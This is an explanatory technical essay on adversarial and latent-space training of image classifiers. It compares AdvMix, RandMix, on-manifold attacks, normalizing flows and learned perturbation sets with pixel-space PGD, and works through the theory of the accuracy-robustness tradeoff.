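Gowal and colleagues used the coarse styles as z∥ and the fine styles as z⊥. Their published code represents a face as 18 rows of 512 numbers. The first eight rows stay fixed and the other ten, 5,120 numbers in all, may vary. For coloured digits, only the styles at the final resolution of 32 by 32 pixels may vary.

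This split comes from StyleGAN's architecture, not the classification task. The generator was trained without the label "smiling", so the fine styles may still carry traces of a smile. The split looks reasonable for smiles, but it is harder to assess for the other three facial attributes in the experiments because Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of those attributes as sensitive.

### Finding the code of a photograph

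StyleGAN can turn a code into a face, but it has no encoder to do the reverse. AdvMix needs a code for every training photograph, so Gowal and colleagues searched for one by gradient descent, with the decoder fixed:

1. Start from the average of many style codes.
2. Decode the current code and compare the result with the photograph. The reconstruction loss adds the squared differences between pixel values to the squared differences between activations, the intermediate values inside a network. The activations come from three layers of VGG-16, a network that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs.
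3. Replace the fine styles with random ones, decode again, and compare the activations with those of the photograph. This is the mixing loss, which has one fifth of the weight.
4. Move the code a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeat. The published code does this 2,000 times.

The mixing loss is there because several codes can decode to the same image. In some of them, the fine styles may encode part of the face's shape, so replacing those styles would change more than the colours. The mixing loss favours codes whose decoded image still resembles the photograph after the fine styles are replaced. It has no pixel term, presumably because the pixel values are supposed to change.

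This search runs once per photograph, before the classifier's training begins. The match is only approximate, which creates a second source of wrong labels. If the reconstruction loses a faint smile, every variation made from it is still labeled "smiling".

### The search for a bad variation

During training, AdvMix looks for fine styles that the current classifier handles badly. The published code works as follows:

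1. Draw a random input for StyleGAN, run it through the mapping network, and keep only the fine styles.
2. Combine them with the coarse styles of the training image, decode, and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the fine styles, working back through the classifier and the decoder.
4. Move every fine-style number by 0.005 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
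5. If a number is now more than 0.03 from its value in step 1, move it back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been seven moves, then start again from a new random draw. After five draws, keep the image with the highest loss.

The algorithm printed in the paper differs slightly. It replaces the original image only with a variant the classifier gets wrong, and it can stop searching once it finds one.

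Steps 3 to 5 are PGD in different coordinates. The allowed set around each draw is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, but its axes are fine-style numbers instead of pixel values. The settings resemble those that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10:

| | Pixel-space training, CIFAR-10 | AdvMix, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the search can change | 3,072 pixel values | 5,120 fine-style values |
| Centre of the ball | the training image | a random fine style |
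| Radius | 8/255, about 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Step size | 2/255, about 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Steps per start | 7 | 7 |
| Random starts | 1 | 5 |

The two radii are almost equal only by coincidence, because style numbers, unlike pixel values, have no fixed scale. Dividing all the style numbers by ten and adjusting the decoder to compensate would produce exactly the same images with a radius of 0.003.

The position of the ball matters more, because pixel-space training searches around the image itself, while AdvMix searches five small regions at random places in the latent space. Most of the large changes therefore come from the random draws. Ideally, Gowal and colleagues would have searched everything that StyleGAN typically produces. StyleGAN's 512 random inputs are the coordinates of a point that nearly always lies about √512, or 22.6, from the origin. The ideal set contains the fine styles made from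 all such points. Searching this set directly would require gradients through the mapping network as well, which they considered inefficient, so they sampled points from it and searched near each one.

RandMix is the same method without the search. It draws one random input, keeps the fine styles that result, and trains on

dec(z∥ of the image, random z⊥)

with the same inverted codes and the same decoder. Suppose the classifier fails on 1% of random fine styles. RandMix then shows it a failing variation in 1% of its training images. With five draws, AdvMix finds at least one about 5% of the time, before the gradient steps add any. Those steps can turn a harmless draw into a failure only if a failing style lies within 0.03 of it. AdvMix therefore shows the classifier more of its failures than RandMix does, but it is far from an exhaustive search for the worst case.

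### A separate decoder for each class

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a year before AdvMix, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) searched latent codes without splitting them. They used VAE-GANs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder that compresses images and a decoder that rebuilds them, trained together. A VAE-GAN adds a GAN's discriminator to make the rebuilt images more realistic. The researchers trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so the decoder for the digit 5 learned only from fives.

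To vary an image with label y, they encoded it with the encoder for that class to get a code z, then solved

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every entry of ζ between −η and η

Here ζ is a change to the code, and η was 0.3. Each of the ten numbers in the code also had to stay between −2 and 2, which covers most codes of a typical image. The search used gradient steps from several random starts. Unlike AdvMix, the search stayed near the image's own code but could change all of it, including the parts that determine shape. One variation removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

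Stutz and colleagues called the results on-manifold adversarial examples. The manifold is the set of images that the data distribution could produce, a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel grids. Their definition requires the original label to remain the most probable one for the changed image. They relied on the class-specific decoders to ensure this, since the label "5" should always be correct for an image from a decoder that can generate only fives.

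That reasoning has a gap, because an image can be a possible five and still be more likely to be a six. Suppose that a certain scrawl makes up one in 10,000 fives but one in 1,000 sixes. The decoder for fives may correctly produce it, but if both digits are equally common, the scrawl is ten times as likely to be a six. The search makes such cases more likely because it looks for images that the classifier assigns to another class.

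The decoders were also imperfect. Stutz and colleagues noted that some variations, such as a misshapen "A", were not strictly on the manifold, and that most of their variations of faces were not very realistic.

Two other experiments used no learned decoder. The first generated its own images by applying random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations to the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so the program that drew the letters served as an exact decoder. The second applied the same kinds of transformation to images from existing datasets and searched for the six transformation parameters that raised the loss most. These transformations preserve the label as long as their limits suit the task. For digits, for example, the limits must prevent a 6 from being rotated far enough to become a 9.

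### Decoders that run backwards exactly

A VAE-GAN that encodes an image and then decodes the unchanged code does not quite reproduce the original. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) suspected that this imperfect reconstruction was why training on VAE-GAN variations lowered accuracy in their tests on small photographs. They replaced the VAE-GAN with a normalizing flow, a generative model whose encoder F is exactly invertible, so its decoder is F⁻¹.

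A flow consists of many simple layers, each easy to undo. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and uses it to scale and shift b:

new b = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, because inverting the flow doesn't require inverting them. Suppose b = 0.4 and, for the given a, the scaling factor exp(s(a)) is 2 and the shift t(a) is 0.1. The new b is 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. Because a has not changed, the inverse can use it to compute the same factor and shift, and recover the original b as (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Rearranging the values between layers lets every value change eventually.

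Training adjusts the flow to give the training images a high probability:

log p(x) = log p(F(x)) + log |det(∂F/∂x)|

The first term on the right is the log density of the code under a simple distribution, typically a standard normal. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

Yüksel and colleagues then varied images in two ways. The random version adds noise n from a standard normal distribution to the code:

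F⁻¹(F(x) + ε · n)

The adversarial version adds the change Δ that raises the classifier's loss most:

F⁻¹(F(x) + Δ*), where Δ* maximises L(f(F⁻¹(F(x) + Δ)), y) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Training uses PGD to search for Δ*. With an ℓ∞ limit, each step follows the sign of the gradient, as in pixel space. With an ℓ2 limit, each step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments limited the random noise to ±0.25 in each number of the code. The adversarial version had an ℓ2 limit of 1 and took three steps of 0.5. An invertible code for a CIFAR-10 image must contain 3,072 numbers, as many as the image, so the random noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 10. The adversarial change is at most about a tenth as long, yet the two produced similar average changes in pixel space, with ℓ2 norms of 4.2 and 4.6. The search evidently found directions in which a short move through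 the latent space changes the image a lot. Because the allowed sets differ, comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of searching.

The label stays correct only because ε is small. The flow for CIFAR-10 has no separate decoder for each class, and its code is not divided into numbers that are relevant to the label and numbers that are not. Because the flow is exactly invertible, decoding an unchanged code returns the original image, and because the decoder is continuous, a tiny change to the code produces a tiny change in the image. Neither property determines how large ε can be before the image changes class, for example from cat to dog.

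The flow assigns a code to every grid of pixel values, including a photograph covered in adversarial noise, so inversion does not keep the search on the manifold. How close the search stays to realistic images depends on how well the flow has learned the data, as Yüksel and colleagues noted. They did not separate the benefit of exact inversion from that of a better generative model, and left this to future work.

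### Variations learned from pairs of images

Another approach is to learn the variation from examples. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a generator on pairs in which one image is an altered version of the other. One experiment used 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including fog, blur and pixelation. Another used changes in lighting, from a dataset of about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

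The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder takes both images of a pair and produces a code for the difference between them. The decoder is trained to reproduce the altered image from this code and the original. A third network, the prior, receives only the original and predicts which codes are likely. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and any mismatch between the encoder and the prior.

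After training, the set of allowed variations of an image x is

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

Here g is the decoder, μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread that the prior predicts, and u is any vector with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. One can sample u at random for data augmentation or search for the worst u with PGD.

The training pairs also help in choosing the radius. For the corruptions, Wong and Kolter used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes of altered images. A radius of 3.9 therefore covers about half of the codes from real examples, whereas the radius of 0.03 in AdvMix has no comparable basis.

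They defined two properties that a learned set should have. The set must contain a close match for each real altered image, and real altered images must have a high probability when u is random. They proved that a low enough training loss leads to both.

One step of the proof shows that a ball around the centre of the latent space contains a code with low reconstruction error. Suppose the average error over normally distributed codes is 0.09, and the ball contains 90% of the probability. Then some code in the ball has an error of at most 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, because if every code in it had a larger error, the average would exceed 0.09. The rest of the proof deals with the difference between the encoder's codes and the prior's. Wong and Kolter cautioned that real autoencoders may never reach the limits at which the error vanishes. In their measurements on corruptions, the average error was 0.005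 for the best match in the set and 0.029 for random members.

The label should stay correct because both images of a pair show the same thing. But the two properties only ensure that the set is not too small, and a set containing every possible image would satisfy the first one perfectly. Neither property rules out a few images that show something else or nothing recognisable, and a search for the highest loss is likely to find them. The risk grows with the radius, because the decoder was trained on few examples with codes far from the centre.

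Wong and Kolter noted that it isn't obvious what variations AdvMix's set will contain, since StyleGAN learns them without examples of any particular change. Their own method gives more control, but it requires collecting paired examples of the change first.

### Variations learned from two collections

Paired images are often impossible to get. A city may have many photographs of traffic signs in sunshine and in snow, but few of the same sign from the same spot in both. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), describes a method that needs only the two collections. He first presented it with Hamed Hassani and George Pappas in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020).

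The method assumes a variation model G(x, v), which takes an image x and a short list of numbers v and returns a varied image. Training then minimises

E [ max over v of L(θ, G(x, v), y) ]

Training on latent-space variations is ordinary pixel-space adversarial training if G(x, v) = x + v and no entry of v may exceed ε in absolute value. If v is an angle and G rotates the image, it is training against rotations. For MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, v can be the red, green and blue values of the background, and G can be a few lines of code.

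For snow, G has to be learned. Robey mainly used MUNIT, an existing system for translating images from one collection into the style of another. It combines two autoencoders with two GANs and separates the content of an image from features such as weather. In his experiments, v consisted of two numbers, which might control whether a sunny scene gets light snow or a blizzard. The aim is for G to turn sunny images and random values of v into outputs with the same distribution as the real snowy images.

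Robey proposed three ways to choose v during training:

- Model-based data augmentation draws k random values for each image and trains on all of them.
- Model-based robust training draws k random values and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training changes v by gradient steps, with a projection back to the allowed set.

All three methods also train on the unmodified images. The first resembles RandMix. AdvMix combines the other two by taking gradient steps from several random draws and keeping the worst result.

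The second method may search less hard than its description suggests. Robey described choosing v separately for each image, but his pseudocode draws sets of values, with one value per image in the batch, and keeps the set with the highest total loss. Easy and hard draws largely cancel across the 64 images in his batches, so a batch's average loss varies only about an eighth as much from draw to draw as a single image's loss. The chosen set is therefore only slightly harder than a random one.

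Robey restricted the method to variation models that preserve the label for every allowed v. A person can check this in advance for a rotation or a background colour, but for a learned model it is an assumption, and matching the two collections does not enforce it. If signs for 50 and 80 were equally common, a model that turned every sunny 50 into a snowy 80 and every sunny 80 into a snowy 50 would match the snowy collection as well as a correct model would. MUNIT's separation of content from weather makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

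Robey also applied variation models to datasets they weren't trained on, which extends the assumption to those datasets. Even a perfect model of snow can violate the assumption, because real snow sometimes covers the sign.

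## Why pixel-space training is the baseline, and what the comparison isolates

AdvMix and pixel-space adversarial training have the same min-max objective and differ only in the set of allowed variations. Nominal training is the special case where the set contains only the original image, so the highest loss over the set is the ordinary loss.

To test whether semantic variations are better training material than small pixel changes, an experiment should change only the set of allowed variations. Gowal and colleagues also wanted to challenge the idea that robustness reduces accuracy, so they needed to compare AdvMix with a method known to reduce it. Pixel-space training is also easy to apply to a new task because it needs a value for ε, but no generative model and no decision about which properties of an image matter.

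### Other work with the same baseline

Yüksel and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes to the latent code of a normalizing flow with an adversarial baseline, PGD on pixels. PGD took ten steps of size 0.008 within a radius of 0.03.

Research on colour changes and rotations also uses pixel-space adversarial training as the baseline. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021) applies changes to an image one after another: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. It compares its training method with published networks trained by PGD and by TRADES. A longer version, *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), poses the same min-max problem with these composite changes as the allowed perturbations, and takes its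 baselines from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

PGD training was still a standard reference in 2026. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine-learning methods. In one of its 140 tasks, agents try to find a better way to train against ℓ∞ attacks. The task's five baselines are standard training, PGD training, TRADES, MART (which puts extra emphasis on misclassified images) and AWP (which also perturbs the network's weights during training). The task measures only robustness to pixel changes, so it doesn't show that PGD training is the strongest baseline for semantic augmentation.

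### Two choices, four cells

Training can also draw a variation at random, which replaces the highest loss over the set with the average loss. Choosing the set and choosing how to pick from it gives four methods:

| Allowed variations | Random choice | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes within the ℓ∞ ball | Random pixel noise | Pixel-space adversarial training |
| Latent variations | RandMix | AdvMix |

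Comparing AdvMix with pixel-space training tests the effect of changing the set of allowed perturbations, while comparing it with RandMix tests the effect of searching that set adversarially instead of sampling from it at random. Nominal training belongs in neither column because its set has only one member, so there is nothing to search or sample. It is the reference point for all four methods, and the comparison between AdvMix and pixel-space training is easy to misread without it.

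Suppose the clean accuracies were 90% for nominal training, 90% for pixel noise, 87% for pixel-space adversarial training, 91% for RandMix and 92% for AdvMix. (These numbers are invented.) AdvMix beats pixel-space adversarial training by five points, but it beats nominal training by only two, because the pixel search lowered accuracy by three. In this example, adversarial search lowers accuracy by three points in pixel space, compared with pixel noise, and raises it by one point in latent space, compared with RandMix.

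Neither Gowal and colleagues nor Yüksel and colleagues reported results for random pixel noise. Gowal and colleagues' appendix adds mixup, Cutout (which blanks out part of an image) and CutMix (which replaces part of one image with part of another), but all three can change pixels by far more than ε. When pixel-space training lowers clean accuracy, these experiments therefore can't separate the effect of small pixel changes from the effect of searching for the worst ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST images with random pixel noise in 2014, but they reported error under attack rather than clean accuracy. Noise of 8/255 would probably change clean accuracy very little, since random changes mostly cancel out, but testing this would have taken very little compute.

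The random column also depends on how often the generator produces each variation, which in principle doesn't affect the worst-case column. If StyleGAN rarely makes green digits, RandMix rarely trains on them, while an ideal search would find them whenever the classifier gets them wrong. This is the main argument for searching in latent space. If it is right, the advantage of AdvMix over RandMix should grow as the generator's output becomes more uneven.

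Tsai and colleagues wrote down a worst-case objective, but to save time they drew the hue, rotation and other semantic values at random during training, so their method was random training for those changes. Hsiung and colleagues used seven gradient steps per change instead. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) falls between random and worst-case training because it gives extreme perturbations less weight than ordinary adversarial training does. It reports better probabilistic robustness, which depends on how often perturbations succeed, and somewhat lower accuracy against worst-case attacks. Which kind of training looks better can therefore depend on whether the test is random or worst-case.

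AdvMix and RandMix also differ in their use of original photographs, which the table does not show. AdvMix's printed algorithm keeps the original photograph unless it finds a misclassified variation, so a classifier that gets every variation right trains on the photograph itself. RandMix, going by its formula, always trains on a decoded image with new fine styles. Since the test images are unmodified photographs, this could favour AdvMix for reasons unrelated to the search. The published code starts from the decoded reconstruction instead, which mostly removes the difference. Using the same share of original photographs in both methods would remove it entirely.

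### The generator and what it knows

Unlike pixel-space training, AdvMix uses a trained generator. For the coloured digits, Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on the training set only, so it saw no extra images. For faces, they used a StyleGAN already trained on FFHQ, a separate collection of face photographs. AdvMix may therefore do better on faces partly because it uses more data.

The flow can be trained on far more data than the classifier. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, Yüksel and colleagues trained the classifier on as few as 600 images and the flow on the full dataset. The flow was also conditional, apparently on the class label, in which case it could pass on label information from images that the classifier wasn't trained on. Another experiment suggests how much the flow's training data can matter. They trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house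 numbers, using random latent noise of the same size from two flows. The classifier reached 84.9% with a flow trained on SVHN and 90.0% with a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

The simplest control is to train the generator only on the classifier's training images. Alternatively, the pixel-space method could use the generator's training images as well. TRADES allows this even if those images have no labels.

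AdvMix is also given the information that the fine styles do not affect the label. If that is true, it is very useful even without adversarial search. For example, if colour is irrelevant to a digit's label, one could convert every image to greyscale and skip the generator. For faces, the equivalent would be to change hue and contrast randomly by a fixed rule. If AdvMix failed to beat such simple methods, its advantage over pixel-space training would come from the information itself and not from how AdvMix uses it.

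A more direct control would run pixel PGD around RandMix images. Both adversarial methods would then use the same generator and the same knowledge but differ in what they search. There is precedent for combining the two steps, as *TASER* (2026) describes an experiment that first augments an image and then perturbs its pixels adversarially.

The generator can also reduce accuracy, because decoded faces are imperfect copies and a classifier trained on them is tested on real photographs. Nominal training on reconstructions with no change of style would measure the size of this loss.

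### Computation and network size

For each training image, AdvMix computes 35 gradients (seven steps from each of five starts), each passing through both StyleGAN and the classifier, while RandMix computes none. Gowal and colleagues did not state how many steps their pixel-space search took. *TASER* uses ten steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255, which is a typical recent setting.

The comparison between AdvMix and RandMix clearly favors AdvMix, because RandMix could use the same computation for more variations or longer training. Robey's second method suggests a useful control, which is to draw 40 random styles, about as many images as AdvMix decodes, and train on the one with the highest loss. If that did as well as AdvMix, the gradient steps would be unnecessary.

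It is less obvious which way the comparison between AdvMix and pixel-space training would shift. A longer pixel search finds harder images, which might lower clean accuracy further and make AdvMix look even better. A fairer comparison would fix the total budget for each method and allow any use of it, including a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks perform poorly under PGD training. Gowal and colleagues used the same small five-layer network for every method, which may hurt pixel-space training the most, so the comparison should be repeated with larger networks.

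Unequal training also affects the work on colour and rotation. Hsiung and colleagues found that training from scratch was unstable, so they started from a network that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They then trained it on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the data), which took between 16 and 55 hours on eight graphics processors. The baselines were published networks that did not get this extra training. In the earlier version by Tsai and colleagues, starting from a TRADES network instead of from scratch raised accuracy under composite semantic attacks by two to three percentage points. A matching control would give the ℓ∞ baseline another 150 epochs of ℓ∞ training.

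### Choosing ε

As ε shrinks to zero, pixel-space training becomes nominal training. Choosing ε by accuracy on held-out clean images, from a range that includes very small values, should therefore give a model about as accurate as nominal training at worst. If a baseline is much less accurate than nominal training on clean images, its ε was not chosen for clean accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues tried radii of 4/255 and 8/255 on faces. Both did worse than nominal training on three of the four attributes. On the fourth, smiling, only 4/255 did better, so whether adversarial training helps depends on ε. A radius of 1/255 or 2/255 might have made a stronger baseline. Yüksel and colleagues reported one radius per norm for PGD on CIFAR-10 but nine configurations of latent training. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score well by luck, especially if researchers choose among them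 using test images.

The fix is to give every method the same number of trials and choose among them using images outside the test set. One can also use more than one radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) includes PGD baselines with a fixed ε and with "uniform" budgets, presumably drawn at random from a range.

### A test of clean accuracy leaves out robustness

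Researchers usually choose a larger ε to resist larger attacks. A comparison of clean accuracy measures the accuracy lost by doing so, but not the robustness gained. Gowal and colleagues wrote that pixel-space training consistently traded clean accuracy for ℓ∞ robustness, but they did not report any method's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. They did test every method against a latent search with ten random starts. AdvMix trains on the same kind of search with five starts, so it should be expected to win that test, just as pixel-space training should under PGD.

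Tsai and colleagues tested the networks against both kinds of attack, and the ranking reversed. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the TRADES network kept 72.6% accuracy and the better of their own two networks kept 68.4%. Under a search over hues, TRADES kept 67.3% and theirs kept 83.2%. However, the ℓ∞ attack had only five steps. AutoAttack reduced TRADES to 53.1% in a ball of almost the same size, so 72.6% is far too high, and a stronger attack could also change the gap between the two networks.

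A fair test would therefore report at least each method's accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack, under a latent search, and on a natural variation that no method trained on. The latent search should use a different generator from the one used in training, because otherwise AdvMix could score well by learning the quirks of its own StyleGAN.

### Rules that already exist

Many of the remaining controls are routine, and Lyu and colleagues enforce them in software. In their ℓ∞ task, an agent may change the training attack and the training loss, but not the data loading, network architectures, optimiser, learning-rate schedule or evaluation attacks. Each baseline must also reproduce its published performance inside the benchmark before a task is accepted, which guards against comparing a new method with a badly implemented old one.

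They also require several test settings, and repeated runs with different random seeds wherever scores vary noticeably. Using several settings mattered in this task, where a training method written by the AI model Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked last of five on MNIST but first of five on both CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100. Gowal and colleagues reported a single accuracy per method, with no spread across repeated runs, so nobody can tell whether RandMix's 0.14 percentage point lead over nominal training on smiles is more than chance.

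## What an ℓ∞ ball contains and what it leaves out

Even with equal budgets and tuning, pixel-space training and latent-space training would use different kinds of images. Much of the difference follows from arithmetic. One example is a ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels represented by 3,072 numbers.

Adding 8/255 to every channel value in an image brightens it by about 3% of the range from black to white and keeps it just inside the ball. Turning a pure red digit green puts the image far outside, because each red pixel goes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), so two of its three channels change by 1, about 32 times ε. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person, but it usually puts the image outside the ball too, because some values at a sharp edge between black and white change by 1.

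The ball limits how much each value can change but not how many values change. At a corner of the ball, every value has changed by exactly ε, up or down. The ℓ2 length of such a perturbation is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

Turning a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ∞ ball excludes this change but contains another that is almost equally large in the ℓ2 norm.

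### Why most directions look like noise

The ball has 2^3,072 corners. Brightening the image uniformly by the maximum amount leads to one of them. Randomly choosing whether to raise or lower each value by that amount leads to a corner that looks like speckle, because neighbouring pixels change independently.

A change of lighting mostly affects neighbouring pixels in similar ways. Perturbations that are constant within each 4 by 4 block of pixels are a rough model of such smooth changes. A 32 by 32 image has 64 blocks and three colour channels, so 192 numbers describe any such perturbation. On average, a random direction in the full 3,072-dimensional space has 192/3,072, or one sixteenth, of its squared length in these patterns. The rest is variation inside the blocks, which looks like grain.

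PGD's steps aren't random, but the ℓ∞ constraint doesn't favor smooth patterns. The perturbations that Stutz and colleagues found with PGD looked much like random noise.

### Do pixel attacks leave the data manifold?

Gowal and colleagues motivated AdvMix with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface. They argued that augmentation and adversarial training are most efficient when the new images stay within the region that real data could occupy.

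In Stutz and colleagues' font experiment, six transformation parameters determine the image of a given letter in a given font, so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

To test whether pixel attacks leave this surface, Stutz and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. It was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation pointed away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got similar results on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. No program generates the EMNIST images exactly, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

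However, almost any perturbation in so many dimensions should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On average, only 6/784 of a random direction's squared length, less than 1%, lies along a six-dimensional manifold. Random noise therefore leaves the manifold too, but it rarely fools a classifier, so leaving the manifold can't by itself explain the errors.

Tanay and Griffin offer one proposal for what is missing. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes their proposal as saying that the decision boundary can be tilted so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the training data consist of a negative point (−1, 0) and a positive point (1, 0). A classifier whose score is the first coordinate plus 50 times the second gets both right. Lowering the second coordinate of the positive point by 0.03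 changes its score from 1 to −0.5. The training data don't rule out the weight of 50, because their second coordinate is always zero.

Stutz and colleagues used the manifold to explain why adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. The network has to learn to handle noise patterns as well as the actual task, which makes learning harder. On-manifold adversarial examples, which could occur in the data, are ordinary generalisation errors, so fixing them should improve clean accuracy. If that is right, a latent search has an advantage over a pixel search, but the size of that advantage depends on how common the errors are. Correcting mistakes that affect one image in a million won't measurably change accuracy.

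The most direct objection to the manifold account is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used an artificial dataset in which the points lie on spheres and a point's distance from the origin determines its class. The attack returned to the sphere after each PGD step, so its examples stayed on the manifold and kept their correct labels, but it still found errors. Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold examples, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* concludes from their result that the manifold hypothesis can't be the full explanation.

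It is also unclear whether on-manifold or off-manifold examples are the bigger problem. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones, but *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on real datasets its on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks, even on adversarially trained networks. It also proves, for synthetic data, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. This would be a good argument for training in latent space if it also held for photographs. But both groups had to approximate the manifold of real images, and there is no obvious way to make a latent attack and a pixel attack equally strong.

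*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stresses that it is hard to decide whether an image is on the manifold, and that defences based on the manifold idea have a poor record. The earlier evidence also comes from easy cases, since the previous geometric studies used synthetic data and small datasets, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

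### Why a larger ball doesn't solve the problem

Increasing ε until the ball contains a change of colour also adds every other perturbation of the same size. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can turn any image uniform grey, which defeats any classifier of photographs, just as it defeats any MNIST classifier. Turning red into green requires ε = 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

More generally, suppose two images with different labels are a distance D apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The image halfway between them is D/2 from each, and no classifier can give it both labels. A classifier therefore can't be robust on both images once ε reaches D/2. Since D is at most 1, this applies to every such pair once ε reaches 1/2.

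On photographs, an ε well below 0.5 can already be too large for adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used ε = 0.125, or 32 brightness levels, to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. They noted that perturbations of this size could change an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible.

### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

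Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a simple distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Their example uses p = 0.95.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

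With d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.2. Subtracting 0.2y from every weak feature changes their mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the sign of their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of at most 0.2 can't flip its sign.

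The proof covers all classifiers, not just these two. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked input whose strong feature matches its label therefore looks like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature does not match its label.

Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 99%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and there the classifier has to side with the weak features to be right. It can make mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it sides with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of cases, and the classifier is right only when it sides with the strong feature. Its robust accuracy is then at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. (In the other 5% of attacked cases, both kinds of feature point to the wrong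 label. Getting those right would mean making even more mistakes on clean inputs, so they don't raise the limit.)

In general, if the clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

The limit is 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the second limit. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

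The result holds for this toy distribution, but Stutz and colleagues questioned whether it describes adversarial examples at all, because the attacker is allowed to change the correct label. The example with 900 features supports their objection. If the strong feature is 1 and the weak features average −0.1, as they typically do after an attack on a positive input, the label −1 is about 3.5 million times as probable as +1. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore giving the most probable label for the perturbed input.

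Tsipras and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some dataset, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features. Robust training stops them from using those features, so their accuracy falls. Only experiments can test this claim, because it is about how networks learn.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

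Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict isn't inherent in real image datasets. They call a distribution r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between classes |
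|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. For the last two datasets, the distances exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the typical ε, and the distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

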